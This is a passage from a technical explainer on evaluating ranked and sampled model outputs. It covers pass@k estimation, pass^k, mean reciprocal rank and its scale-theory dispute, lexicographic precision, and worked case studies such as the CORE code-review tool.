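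Kazdan and colleagues predict pass@k at large k from how the success probability p varies between problems. They assume that the values of p follow a *beta distribution*, a family of curves between 0 and 1 with two adjustable numbers, α and β. If both numbers are large, most problems have similar values of p, as for model C. If both are small, most values lie close to 0 or 1, as for model D. The average p is α / (α + β).

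The method chooses the α and β that make the observed counts of passes and failures most probable, which is called a beta-binomial fit. A problem with no passes in five samples then counts as weak evidence of a low p, and not as proof that p is zero. From α and β, the predicted pass@k is:

pass@k = 1 − [β / (α + β)] × [(β + 1) / (α + β + 1)] × ... × [(β + k − 1) / (α + β + k − 1)]

A third model, E, has α = 0.3 and β = 0.7. Its pass@1 is 0.3, the same as for models C and D. Its pass@10 is 0.62, and its pass@100 is 0.81. Pass@k rises more slowly as k grows because the problems still unsolved after many attempts are the hardest.

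Kazdan and colleagues compared their method with two older ones. The first plots the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k for small k, fits a straight line and extends it. The fit treats the points as independent, though they come from the same samples, and a line that fits small k may not hold for large k. The second method also uses a beta distribution, but it first sorts the observed success rates into bins, which puts too many problems' success rates close to zero.

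The data were records of 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems from several sources, including Code Contests, a collection of competitive programming problems, and MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Values of pass@k computed from the full records, for k from 10 to 1,000, served as the ground truth. Each method then predicted these values from far fewer samples. The main comparison used 10,000 samples in total, or 50 to 100 per problem.

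The new method's predictions were the closest to the truth on both the coding and the mathematics problems. Extending a straight line often gave impossible pass rates above 1, and the method with bins consistently underestimated pass rates at large k. For some models, the new method's mean squared error was less than a tenth of the older methods', so its typical error was less than a third of theirs.

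They also changed how an evaluator allocates samples. Each new sample goes to the problem with the fewest successes so far, or, if several are tied, to the one with the fewest attempts. Easy problems need few samples when k is large. For example, a hundred attempts will almost certainly include a success whether p is 0.25 or 0.75. For a simpler estimator, Kazdan and colleagues calculated that the best allocation gives the most samples to problems where p is about 1/(2k), or one in 2,000 for k = 1,000.

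This way of sampling did better than equal sampling on artificial data when a few problems were much harder than the rest. On the real data, Kazdan and colleagues could not separate its benefit from the benefit of the better fit.

One artificial test should count for little because its data exactly matched the new method's assumption that p follows a beta distribution. The test used 64 problems with values of p drawn evenly between 0 and 1, which is a beta distribution with α = β = 1. With four samples per problem, or 256 in total, the new method's typical error in pass@1000 was about 0.004, compared with about 0.17 for the method with bins.

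The beta assumption fails when some problems are impossible for the model. A beta distribution gives every problem some chance of success, so the predicted pass@k always approaches 1 as k grows. Kazdan and colleagues constructed a case in which half the problems have p = 0.3 and half have p = 0, so the true pass@k levels off at 0.5. When the samples were divided equally among the problems, the method's predictions were too high, because a few failures aren't enough to tell an impossible problem from a hard one. Giving more samples to the hard problems brought the predictions close to the truth much faster.

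The tests also couldn't measure success probabilities much below one in 10,000, even with 10,000 attempts, and large AI companies need predictions for k far beyond 1,000. Kazdan and colleagues think that fitting a power law, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic plot, might work better for companies that can afford many more samples.

### Someone has to pick the best candidate

The main objection to all best-of-k scores is that they are computed as if the user could always pick the best candidate without effort. A user who has no way to choose among ten programs and runs one at random succeeds with probability p, the same as with a single sample.

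For Codex, choosing one of a hundred programs by average log-probability gained 6.8 percentage points over a single sample, about 17% of the 39.8 points that a perfect choice would have gained. When at least one of the hundred programs was correct, this method chose a correct one a little over half the time.

The 17% comes from an early model and a crude way to choose a candidate, so it is not a general estimate. It shows that pass@100 can be far above the success rate a user would get.

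The objection is less serious when users can easily check candidates. Programmers with thorough tests can run them on every program and keep one that passes, so pass@k describes their situation well. Mathematicians whose software checks proofs automatically are in the same position. Pass@k also measures some risks well. Kazdan and colleagues applied their method to repeated attempts to get a model to comply with harmful requests. An attacker who sends the same request a thousand times needs only one success and will usually recognize it.

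When there is no way to check the answers, a common substitute is majority voting, which returns the most frequent answer. Voting works if the correct answer is more common than any single wrong one. But a large k raises pass@k mostly on problems where correct answers are rare. If 10% of the samples give the right answer and 30% give the same wrong answer, pass@10 is 0.65, but voting usually returns the wrong answer, and does so more often as the number of samples grows.

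Review comments are even harder to evaluate, because two good comments on the same code may have nothing in common, and no test can tell a good one from a bad one. For BLEU@k, the evaluator finds the best candidate by comparing each with the human reviewer's comment, which a developer using the tool would not have. BLEU@10 is therefore an upper limit on the BLEU score that any method of choosing among the ten candidates could reach. It does not measure how close a person would come to that limit.

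### When every attempt has to succeed

Pass@k suits a user who can try several times and keep the best result. Other users need a model to succeed every time, for example when it processes the same kind of invoice each day and nobody checks the result. The measure for them is the probability that all k attempts succeed, which some papers write as pass^k. For a single problem it is:

pass^k = p^k

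By the same argument about groups, the unbiased estimator is the share of groups of k samples that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). If 3 of 10 samples pass, the estimate for k = 2 is 3/45, or about 0.067. The simple method gives (3/10)^2 = 0.09, so here its estimate is too high instead of too low.

At k = 1, pass@k and pass^k are equal. As k grows, pass@k never falls and pass^k never rises. The three models with a pass@1 of 0.3 differ greatly at k = 10.

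| Model | At least one of 10 succeeds | All 10 succeed |
|---|---|---|
| C: 30% chance on every problem | 0.97 | 0.000006 |
| D: always solves 30% of problems, never the rest | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| E: beta distribution with α = 0.3, β = 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.066 |

A programmer with good tests should choose model C, which almost always produces a correct program within ten attempts. For the unattended process, model D is the only reasonable choice of the three. It fails on 70% of the problems, but always the same ones, so its owner can identify them and give them to a person.

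## Mean reciprocal rank

A best-of-k score is the same whether the best candidate comes first or last among the k. *Mean reciprocal rank*, or MRR, is higher the earlier the first correct candidate appears. The *reciprocal rank* of an instance is 1 / r, where r is the position of its first correct candidate. It is 1 if the top candidate is correct, 0.5 if the first correct candidate is in second place, 0.333 if it is in third place, and so on. An instance with no correct candidate has a reciprocal rank of 0. MRR is the average over all N instances:

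MRR = (sum of 1 / r over all instances) / N

MRR@k is the same average with a cut-off, so an instance counts as 0 if its first correct candidate comes after position k.

For the five code changes, model A's reciprocal ranks are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, so its MRR is 0.6. Model B's are 0.5, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25 and 0.2, so its MRR is about 0.357.

| k | MRR@k, model A | MRR@k, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
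| 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.317 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.357 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.357 |

At k = 1, MRR@k equals the hit rate, because each reciprocal rank can only be 1 or 0. At larger k, the two measures differ. Model B's hit rate passes model A's at k = 4 and reaches 1, but its MRR stays well below model A's, because a correct comment in second place counts half as much as one in first place.

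Candidates far down the list hardly affect MRR. An instance whose first correct candidate is in position 11 has a reciprocal rank of 1/11, or about 0.09, so extending the lists from ten candidates to a thousand can raise MRR by at most 1/11.

### The TREC-8 question-answering track

*Best-Case Retrieval Evaluation* (Diaz, 2023) traces mean reciprocal rank to William Cooper, who proposed in 1968 to score a search by the position of its first relevant result. Kantor and Voorhees later took the reciprocal of that position for TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, a yearly US event where research groups test their systems on the same data. They wanted changes near the top of the list to count for more, as they would for an impatient person looking for one item.

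MRR was the official score of a new question-answering task at TREC-8 in 1999. TREC's *Question Answering Track* describes the aim as encouraging systems that return answers instead of lists of documents. The task had 200 factual questions with short answers. Systems could return up to five ranked answers per question, so the score was an MRR@5. Each answer was a piece of text of at most 50 or 250 bytes, along with the document it came from.

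The TREC organizers' own assessment, *Reciprocal Rank*, lists three merits. The first is that reciprocal rank equals average precision when there is only one relevant item. Average precision is an older measure that averages the precision at the position of each relevant item. If the only relevant item is in position 4, the precision there is 1/4, which is also the reciprocal rank. The second merit is that reciprocal rank "averages well", which other researchers later disputed. The third is that it can handle questions with no correct answer. Such a question has a reciprocal rank of 0, but it has no obvious value in an average of the positions themselves.

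They also listed three drawbacks. A question could receive only six scores: 1, 0.5, 0.333, 0.25, 0.2 and 0. A system got no credit for returning more than one correct answer. A system that returned nothing when it couldn't find an answer scored 0, the same as one that returned five wrong answers.

Rewarding a system for accurately estimating how likely its answers are to be right turned out to be hard. The information retrieval researcher Tetsuya Sakai examined a later measure for question answering, the confidence-weighted score, which depends on how well a system ranks its answers by confidence. It measures only the system's relative confidence across questions. Two systems at TREC in 2002 had nearly the same score although one answered 28 more questions.

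### What reciprocal rank leaves out

Like the hit rate, reciprocal rank ignores every correct candidate after the first. If a code change has four defects, a tool that points out all four in its first four comments scores 1, and so does a tool that points out one defect and then writes nine wrong comments.

The score also doesn't depend on how good the first correct candidate is. A comment about a misspelled variable name and a comment about a security hole each get a reciprocal rank of 1 if they come first in their own lists and the judge marks them correct. With graded labels, the score can depend heavily on which grades count as correct. If the first comment is partially accurate and the second is fully accurate, the reciprocal rank is 1 if partial accuracy counts and 0.5 if it doesn't.

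Sakai proposed Q-measure for data with several grades of relevance and tested it against reciprocal rank on a set of questions. Graded measures don't require a relevance threshold, but someone has to decide how much each grade is worth.

### MRR is not the average position

The inverse of MRR is the harmonic mean of the first correct candidates' positions, which is the inverse of the average of their inverses. Large positions have little effect on a harmonic mean because their inverses are all close to 0. An MRR of 0.5 therefore doesn't generally mean that the arithmetic mean of the positions is 2.

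If the first correct candidates for two instances are in positions 1 and 3, the average position is 2. The MRR is (1 + 1/3) / 2 = 0.667, and its inverse is 1.5, which is lower than the average position.

An MRR of 0.5 can also arise in very different ways:

| First correct positions | MRR | Average position |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 0.5 | 3.33 |
| 1, 1, none, none | 0.5 | undefined |

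In the last row, the model has no correct candidate for half of the instances, and "second place on average" describes none of them.

When every instance has a correct candidate, the inverse of MRR is never larger than the average position of the first correct candidate, and the two are equal only if all the positions are the same. Treating the inverse as the average therefore makes the model look better whenever the positions differ, and the error can be large. If the first correct candidate is in position 1 for half the instances and position 100 for the other half, the MRR is 0.505, which could be misread as about two candidates per instance. A person who reads from the top until the first correct candidate would read 50.5 on average.

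Heumüller and Ortmeier suggest that recall at k and MRR could indicate how many candidates a developer would need to examine. Recall at several values of k can indicate this, but a single MRR value can't. The average position of the first correct candidate can, if we decide what to count for instances with no correct candidate. If a developer reads all ten comments before giving up, they read an average of (1 + 1 + 1 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 4.6 comments per code change with model A and 3.2 with model B. By this measure model B is better, though its MRR is much lower.

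### Whether reciprocal ranks can be averaged

The discrepancy between those two averages is central to a dispute that began among information retrieval researchers in 2017. The dispute concerns the types of scale that the psychologist S. S. Stevens described in 1946. On an *ordinal* scale, only the order of the values is meaningful. A patient who rated their pain eight yesterday and four today is in less pain, but not necessarily half as much. On an *interval* scale, the differences between values are meaningful too. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. Under Stevens's rules, a researcher may take the mean of values on an interval scale, but only the median (the middle value in sorted order) on an ordinal one.

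Two more fictional models, F and G, show why this matters. On three instances, model F's first correct candidates are in positions 1, 3 and 3, and model G's are all in position 2.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal ranks | 1, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| Mean reciprocal rank | 0.556 | 0.5 |
| Median reciprocal rank | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| Average position | 2.33 | 2 |

The mean favors model F and the median favors model G.

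Fuhr (2017), in *Some Common Mistakes in IR Evaluation, and How They Can Be Avoided*, puts MRR first on a list of mistakes. The score falls by 0.5 from position 1 to position 2, but by only 0.167 from position 2 to position 3. It also falls by 0.5 from position 2 to finding nothing, so dropping from first to second place lowers the score as much as dropping from second place to no result at all. Fuhr concludes that reciprocal rank is only an ordinal scale and that nobody should average it.

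On this view, G is better than F because its median reciprocal rank is higher. But the median can stay the same when a model fails on more instances, which is a serious weakness. Suppose G had no correct candidate for the third instance. Its reciprocal ranks would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and its median would still be 0.5. G would still rank above F, even though G would fail on a third of the instances and F always has a correct candidate in the first three. Similarly, model A's median reciprocal rank is 1, although it fails on two code changes out of five.

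*Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* (Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr, 2021) offers a way to keep the mean. The method sorts every score that a measure can produce for lists of a given length, then replaces each score with its position in that order. For lists of five, the possible reciprocal ranks of 0, 0.2, 0.25, 0.333, 0.5 and 1 become six evenly spaced values, which can be written as 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The new scores keep individual lists in the same order. On this scale model F averages 0.733 and model G averages 0.8, so G again scores higher.

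Their deeper argument is about *meaningfulness*. In measurement theory, a statement is meaningful if it stays true, or stays false, under every change of numbers that the scale permits. In one of their examples, the mean temperature is lower in Paris than in Rome, at 10.4 against 11.2 degrees Celsius, and it is still lower after conversion to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale permits any change that preserves the order, such as replacing the scores 1, 0.5 and 0.333 with 1, 0.667 and 0.333. Model F has a higher mean than G before this replacement and a lower one after it, while G has the higher median both times. If reciprocal rank is only ordinal, "F has the higher mean" is true only because of the numbers chosen.

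They also applied equal steps to seven measures, including reciprocal rank, on several TREC collections. This changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly. The choice of scale therefore matters in practice, but these results don't show which set of decisions was right.

When ranks are scored in equal steps, an instance with no correct candidate counts as if the correct one were just past the end of the list, so the length of the list can change which model scores higher. At k = 5, model A averages 0.6 and model B 0.56. At k = 10, model A still averages 0.6 but model B averages 0.78, although every correct comment has kept its position. Ferrante and colleagues point out that list length affects the scale and suggest using a fixed length. This makes a comparison consistent, but the choice of length may still determine which model wins. Each model's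 MRR is the same at both cut-offs.

Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, argues that the unequal steps between reciprocal ranks are not a defect if they reflect how useful a result is to the user. In his example, a fictional search company learns that its users would pay 1 cent for a page of results whose first relevant item is at the top, 0.5 cents if it is second, 0.33 cents if it is third and 0.25 cents if it is fourth. In a sample of ten searches, five pages have the first relevant item at the top, one has it second, three have it third and one has it fourth. The company can expect 6.75 cents in total, or an average of 0.675 cents per search, which is also the MRR of the sample.

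Under this price list, model F would earn 1.67 cents from its three instances and model G would earn 1.5 cents. Both are sums of money, so they can be compared, and the company should choose F.

Moffat replies that equal steps also assume something about users. They imply that users find a fall from position 99 to position 100 as bad as a fall from position 1 to position 2, which he considers implausible. An argument against reciprocal rank should therefore rest on what users find useful, not on the spacing of the scores. Moffat acknowledges that Sakai had already asked in 2020 why users could never consider a drop from first to second place as bad as a drop from second place to nothing.

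The argument depends on evidence for the prices, and the prices here are invented. Moffat suggests that experiments like Sakai and Zeng's could establish which measures match users' judgments. Sakai and Zeng showed people two pages of results side by side and asked which was more relevant overall.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, reply that equal spacing is part of the definition of an interval scale, so a good reason for assigning certain numbers to certain results does not give those numbers the properties of one. They add that Moffat uses "meaningful" in the everyday sense of "making sense", while their argument concerns whether a conclusion survives a change of scale. They explain that their procedure keeps the order a measure already implies and makes averaging safe, and is not meant to make the measure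 describe users better.

They apply the first point to another of Moffat's examples, a university that pays its four ranks of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. They think a mean can't be computed because these salaries aren't equally spaced.

Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, challenges the equal-spacing requirement with an example in which eight professors earn an average of $812.50 a week. Nicola Ferro told Moffat by email that this average is inappropriate once it is clear that no other salary levels exist. Moffat infers that the same average would presumably become acceptable if the university also had salary levels of $800, $900 and $950 that nobody received. An average of eight known sums of money shouldn't depend on sums that nobody is paid, which is a strong argument against requiring equal spacing for a mean.

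Moffat also makes a weaker argument, comparing the mean to the point where a beam balances, which exists wherever the weights are placed. This shows that a mean can always be calculated, but the dispute is about what we can conclude about the systems from a difference between two means.

On that question the two sides are closer than they appear. Moffat accepts that averages change when the scores change, because in his view each set of scores measures something different. Ferrante and colleagues accept that a measure should reflect users. What decides between F and G is therefore how much second and third place are worth. If first place is worth 1, second place v and third place w, then model F is better exactly when:

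v < (1 + 2w) / 3

With w = 1/3, the tipping point is v = 0.556, slightly above the 0.5 that reciprocal rank gives second place. A team whose developers rarely look past the first comment has reason to prefer F. If every extra comment takes the same time to read, G is better. A narrow lead in MRR is weak evidence unless there is a reason to value second place at half as much as first.

Few papers give such a reason. The organizers of the 2023 European Conference on Information Retrieval asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that described reciprocal rank as "difficult to interpret as interval scale". Moffat wrote his 2023 essay partly for researchers who felt that such criticism had harmed them. He is not "a great fan" of reciprocal rank, but wants others to be free to use it if they can justify it.

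Ferrante and colleagues' objection also applies to fractional recall. Fractional recall increases in steps of 1/2 for an instance with two correct items and 1/3 for an instance with three, so in their view averaging over such instances mixes different scales. The objection doesn't apply to the hit rate, which has only two values, 0 and 1, because two values are always equally spaced.

### Ties between good systems

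Apart from the dispute about scales, reciprocal rank has a practical problem in that it often gives two systems the same score, particularly when both are good.

Diaz calculates how often this happens by chance. Suppose a list has n candidates, of which m are correct, and the first correct one is in position r. If a second list has its m correct candidates in random positions, the probability that its first correct candidate is also in position r is:

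probability of a tie = C(n − r, m − 1) / C(n, m)

The numerator counts the ways to place the other m − 1 correct candidates below position r. With ten candidates and one correct, the probability is 0.1 for every position. With four correct, it is 0.4 for position 1, 0.27 for position 2 and 0.17 for position 3. Ties therefore become more common at the top of the list as the number of correct candidates grows.

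Real systems don't place correct candidates at random. Diaz examined their results on several public test collections and found that ties at position 1 were much more frequent than the formula predicts. These ties were especially common in the 2021 TREC Deep Learning track, where many systems put a relevant item first.

Diaz's remedy, *lexicographic precision*, breaks ties by comparing later correct candidates. If the first correct candidates in two lists are at the same position, it compares the positions of the second, then the third, and so on until it finds a difference. The list with the earlier candidate at that point ranks higher. The name refers to the way dictionaries order words, letter by letter. Two lists tie only if their correct candidates are in the same positions. With four correct candidates among ten, reciprocal rank has seven possible values, while lexicographic precision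 distinguishes all 210 possible arrangements.

Suppose two tools each return ten comments on a change with four defects. Tool X points out a different defect in each of comments 1, 3, 7 and 10, and tool Y does so in comments 1, 4, 5 and 6. Both have a reciprocal rank of 1. X's second correct comment is in position 3 and Y's is in position 4, so lexicographic precision favors X. A researcher can score this preference as the difference between the reciprocals at that point, 1/3 − 1/4 = 0.083, or count every win as 1.

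Diaz justifies the tie-breaking rule by looking at the users a ranking serves best. As in the defense of recall, different users may want different items. With four correct items, a user could want any of 15 sets. The highest-ranked correct item is in 8 of them. The second is the first useful item in 4, the third in 2, and the last in 1. Reciprocal rank measures how well a ranking serves the best-served users, and the tie-breaking rule moves on to the next best-served group when two rankings serve the first group equally well. Total search efficiency depends on the worst-served user, so it would favor tool Y, which points out all four defects by comment 6, while X needs ten comments.

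In tests on search and recommendation data, Diaz found that lexicographic precision correlated strongly with reciprocal rank and distinguished between systems considerably better. Lexicographic precision does not help when each instance has only one correct candidate, as in the evaluation of CORE, because if two systems tie on that candidate's rank, there is nothing else to compare.

Lexicographic precision also compares lists in pairs without scoring each one, so its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose tools X, Y and Z rank in that order on one instance, Y, Z, X on the second and Z, X, Y on the third. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two of the three instances.

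Moffat's preferred alternative is rank-biased precision with its parameter set to 0.5. A correct candidate adds 0.5 to a list's score in position 1, 0.25 in position 2, 0.125 in position 3 and so on. Each position is worth more than all the later positions together, so this score puts any two lists of the same length in the same order as Diaz's rule. Tool X scores 0.634 and tool Y 0.609. Because each list has its own score, the averages can't produce a cycle in which one tool beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first.

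## Why recall at k and MRR are reported together

Evaluations of ranked lists often report recall at k at a few cut-offs and a single MRR for the same lists. Heumüller and Ortmeier call the two measures complementary. When recall at k means the hit rate, both depend only on the position of each instance's first correct candidate, and an exact formula links them.

### MRR as a weighted average of hit rates

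The formula starts from a fact about fractions. For any k:

1 / (k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1)

Adding up these terms from k = r onward cancels everything except the first fraction, 1/r, because each subtracted fraction reappears with a plus sign in the next term. Therefore:

1/r = 1 / (r(r + 1)) + 1 / ((r + 1)(r + 2)) + 1 / ((r + 2)(r + 3)) + ...

For r = 2, the sum is 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/20 and so on, which approaches 1/2.

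If an instance's first correct candidate is in position r, the left side is its reciprocal rank. The right side has one term for every cut-off from r upward, and these are exactly the cut-offs at which the instance counts as a hit. Averaging over all instances gives:

MRR = sum over all k of (hit rate at k) / (k(k + 1))

MRR@K ignores correct candidates below position K, so it treats the hit-rate curve as flat from K onward. The remaining weights add up to 1/K, and the formula becomes:

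MRR@K = sum over k from 1 to K − 1 of (hit rate at k) / (k(k + 1)), plus (hit rate at K) / K

The table gives the weights for MRR@10 and applies them to model B.

| k | Weight | Hit rate, model B | Weight × hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 0.4 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.083 | 0.6 | 0.050 |
| 4 | 0.050 | 0.8 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.033 | 1.0 | 0.033 |
| 6 | 0.024 | 1.0 | 0.024 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 1.0 | 0.018 |
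| 8 | 0.014 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.011 | 1.0 | 0.011 |
| 10 | 0.100 | 1.0 | 0.100 |

The last column adds up to 0.357, the same MRR as averaging the five reciprocal ranks directly. The weights add up to 1, so MRR@10 is a weighted average of the hit rates at k = 1 through 10, with half of the weight on k = 1 and three quarters on the first three values of k. Recall at k is the hit rate at a single k.

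Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, derives a closely related sum for search results. It uses the number of relevant items among the first k instead of the hit rate, so the two sums agree only when each instance has one correct item. For the code change with four defects, which the tool pointed out in comments 2, 4, 8 and 10, the reciprocal rank is 0.5, but Carterette's sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/10 = 0.975. Dividing by the four defects gives 0.244, which is also the result of applying the weights to fractional recall. Published recall figures can therefore be converted to MRR only if they report the hit rate.

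### Why model A has the higher MRR and model B the higher recall at 5

Model A has the higher MRR because it leads model B in hit rate at small k, where the weights are largest. Its hit rate is 0.6 higher at k = 1, which adds 0.3 to its lead in MRR, and 0.2 higher at k = 2, which adds 0.033. Model B has the higher hit rate from k = 4 onward, but this reduces model A's lead by only 0.09.

Model B couldn't have overtaken A without ranking some correct comments first. If it had put a correct comment second on all five changes, its hit rate would have been 1.0 from k = 2 onward, and its MRR would have been 0.5.

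Dividing MRR@K by the hit rate at K gives the average reciprocal rank of the instances that have a correct candidate in the list. This is 0.6 / 0.6 = 1 for model A and 0.357 / 1.0 = 0.357 for model B. MRR@K is thus the product of how often the model finds a correct candidate and how high it ranks the ones it finds, so a low score can come from either factor. Reporting recall at the same cut-off lets readers tell which.

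The two metrics can also rank real models differently. Heumüller and Ortmeier describe a 2023 comparison by Lin and Thongtanunam of models that rewrite code during review. At k = 10, CodeT5 matched the developer's final code exactly on 22% of instances and GraphCodeBERT on 18%, but GraphCodeBERT had the higher MRR. If the MRR covers the same ten candidates, it is a weighted average of the hit rates at k = 1 through 10, so GraphCodeBERT must have had the higher hit rate at some smaller k.

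Gunjal, Khemnar and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Retrieval for Government Scheme Search in English and Marathi*, warn that a gain in precision, recall or MRR doesn't imply a gain in the others. They combined keyword search with two language models to search 64 public schemes. One combination had the best MRR (0.879, with recall of 0.946) and the other had the best recall (0.950, with an MRR of 0.872). The warning is right, but their results support it only weakly. Moving the first relevant scheme from second place to first in two of the 150 test queries would produce the same gap in MRR. Their recall is also fractional and has no fixed cut-off, so the formula doesn't apply to it.

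In *A Unified Framework for Rank-based Evaluation Metrics for Link Prediction*, Hoyt, Berrendorf and colleagues (2022) study models that predict missing facts in a database by ranking possible answers. They consider the hit rate less suitable than MRR for comparing models because it treats all positions below the cut-off alike. They describe MRR as a "soft" version of the hit rate, and note that researchers often use MRR to decide when to stop training.

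MRR is convenient because it is a single number with no cut-off to choose, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether to adopt a tool that shows five suggestions. A recall at 5 of 0.6 means that three in five requests have a correct suggestion on the screen, whereas an MRR of 0.6 does not directly give that proportion.

### When only the order changes

MRR is most useful beside recall when two systems return the same candidates in a different order. *Evaluating AST-Derived Knowledge Graph Retrieval for AIOps Incident Diagnosis in Apache Kafka* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tests this on Kafka, a system for passing data between programs. Each of the 315 queries describes a fault and has exactly one correct result among 1,600 log messages in Kafka's source code.

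The simplest method compared vectors and put the correct message among the first 20 for 301 queries. A second model, which reads the query and a message together, then reordered those 20. Reordering can't add or remove a message, so recall at 20 stayed at 0.956. MRR@20 fell from 0.751 to 0.697, about as much as if the correct message had slipped from first to second place for 34 queries. Recall at 20 alone would not have shown that reordering made the ranking worse.

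They also tested HippoRAG, a published system that has a language model extract names and relations from the text, links them in a graph and ranks messages by their connections to the query. They ran ColBERTv2, the search model HippoRAG is built on, by itself for comparison. The last column of the table is MRR@20 divided by recall at 20.

| Method | Recall at 20 | MRR@20 | Average reciprocal rank when found |
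|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 0.956 | 0.751 | 0.79 |
| Vector search, reordered | 0.956 | 0.697 | 0.73 |
| ColBERTv2 alone | 0.803 | 0.552 | 0.69 |
| HippoRAG | 0.308 | 0.110 | 0.36 |
| HippoRAG with blending | 0.648 | 0.219 | 0.34 |

The blending option mixes ColBERTv2's own scores into the ranking for many of the queries. It doubled HippoRAG's MRR entirely by finding more of the correct messages, not by ordering them better. Recall also doubled, and the correct messages that HippoRAG found ranked no higher on average than before.

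### The CORE study

Siow and colleagues reported both measures for CORE, a tool that recommends past review comments. In July 2019 they collected 85,423 comments from 19 popular Java projects on GitHub. After removing authors' replies and non-English comments, they had 57,260 pairs of a code change and a review comment, and used 40,082 for training, 2,863 for validation and 14,315 for testing.

CORE reads both the code change and the comment as words and as characters, because code is full of invented names that rarely occur twice. It then scores how relevant the comment is to the change. During training, Siow and colleagues paired each change with its real comment and with five comments from other changes, so that the model also learned what an irrelevant comment looks like.

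For each change in the test, CORE ranked the reviewer's actual comment within a random set of 50. Siow and colleagues also removed parts of CORE one at a time to measure how much each contributed.

| Version | MRR | Recall at 1 | Recall at 3 | Recall at 5 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 0.234 | 0.113 | 0.247 | 0.333 | 0.482 |
| Without attention | 0.233 | 0.107 | 0.246 | 0.339 | 0.498 |
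| Without characters | 0.103 | 0.026 | 0.077 | 0.123 | 0.233 |
| Without words | 0.091 | 0.020 | 0.062 | 0.102 | 0.202 |

Removing either the characters or the words lowered all five scores to near the level of a random order, so they all lead to the same conclusion. The effect of removing the attention mechanism is harder to judge, because CORE then ranked the reviewer's comment first for about 86 fewer of the 14,315 test changes but placed it in the first ten for about 229 more.

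MRR barely moved because the loss in recall at k = 1 and the gains at larger k nearly cancel. Recall at 1 has a weight of 0.5 in MRR, so its fall of 0.006 lowers MRR by 0.003. The gain of 0.016 at k = 10 adds back about 0.0016 if it also holds for all longer lists, and the smaller gains between k = 5 and k = 9 add a little more. The two versions have nearly the same MRR, but a team that shows developers one comment should prefer the full version, and a team that shows ten should prefer the reduced one.

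CORE's scores also depended on the length of the code change. MRR, recall at 1 and recall at 10 were all lowest for changes of fewer than 25 tokens and highest for changes of 50 to 74 tokens. MRR was 0.195 for the first group and 0.242 for the second.

For one change, CORE ranked the reviewer's comment 30th. This gives a reciprocal rank of 0.033 and counts as a miss in all four recall columns. Both the change and the comment CORE recommended instead concerned assertions, so Siow and colleagues thought CORE had understood the main point. Neither measure reflects this, because only the reviewer's own comment counted as correct.

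Siow and colleagues also rebuilt the 2018 tool by Gupta and Sundaresan, which they call DeepMem. Their copy had a recall at 10 of 0.208, close to the 0.227 the original paper reported, but its MRR was 0.093, less than half the original 0.2. Recall at 10 alone would suggest that the copy was nearly as good as the original. Siow and colleagues attribute the difference to their data lacking the lines of code around each change. The two studies used different data, so other causes are possible.

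They also asked 12 experienced developers at Alibaba about a sample of CORE's recommendations, and all 12 agreed that the tool could help in practice. This is weak evidence for the scores, because the developers answered a general question and didn't compare CORE with another tool.

### Estimating an MRR from published hit rates

Even a few reported hit rates limit what the MRR can be. The differences between them give the share of queries whose first correct candidate falls in each range of positions. MRR is lowest if all of those candidates are at the bottom of their range and highest if all are at the top.

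For CORE, the calculation is as follows.

| Position of the correct comment | Share of changes | Lowest contribution to MRR | Highest contribution to MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 2–3 | 0.134 | 0.045 | 0.067 |
| 4–5 | 0.086 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| 6–10 | 0.149 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 11–50 | 0.518 | 0.010 | 0.047 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.273 |

The MRR must therefore lie between about 0.200 and 0.273, and the reported 0.234 does. Spreading the instances evenly within each range of ranks gives an estimate of 0.228. The reported value is slightly higher, as expected if a working model places more correct comments near the top of each range than near the bottom.

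Hit rates at four cutoffs narrow the possible range of the MRR much more than a single hit rate does. If Siow and colleagues had published only their recall at 10 of 0.482, the MRR could have been anywhere from 0.059 to 0.529.

The same method can catch errors, because an MRR outside the bounds means that one of the published numbers is wrong or that the paper defines a measure differently. It can also show which version of MRR a paper reports. Without the last range, the table gives bounds of 0.190 and 0.226 for CORE's MRR@10. The reported 0.234 is above the upper bound, so it must include comments ranked below tenth.

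Both bounds are guaranteed only when recall at k is a hit rate. Fractional recall is never higher than the hit rate, so it still gives a valid lower bound on MRR, but the upper bound it gives can be too low.

### What MRR adds to a best-of-k score

If the model orders its candidates, MRR adds information about that order, which a best-of-k score leaves out. For graded scores such as BLEU, applying MRR's weights to the best-of-k scores also accounts for order, without a threshold for what counts as correct. For the three comments that scored 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, weighting the best-of-k scores at k = 1, 2 and 3 by 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3 gives 0.35. If the comment that scored 0.5 had come first, the result would be 0.5.

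Random samples have no meaningful order, and for them MRR adds nothing. Suppose that each sample is correct with probability p, independently of the others. The first correct sample is in position r with probability p(1 − p)^(r − 1), so the expected reciprocal rank is the sum over all r of:

p(1 − p)^(r − 1) / r

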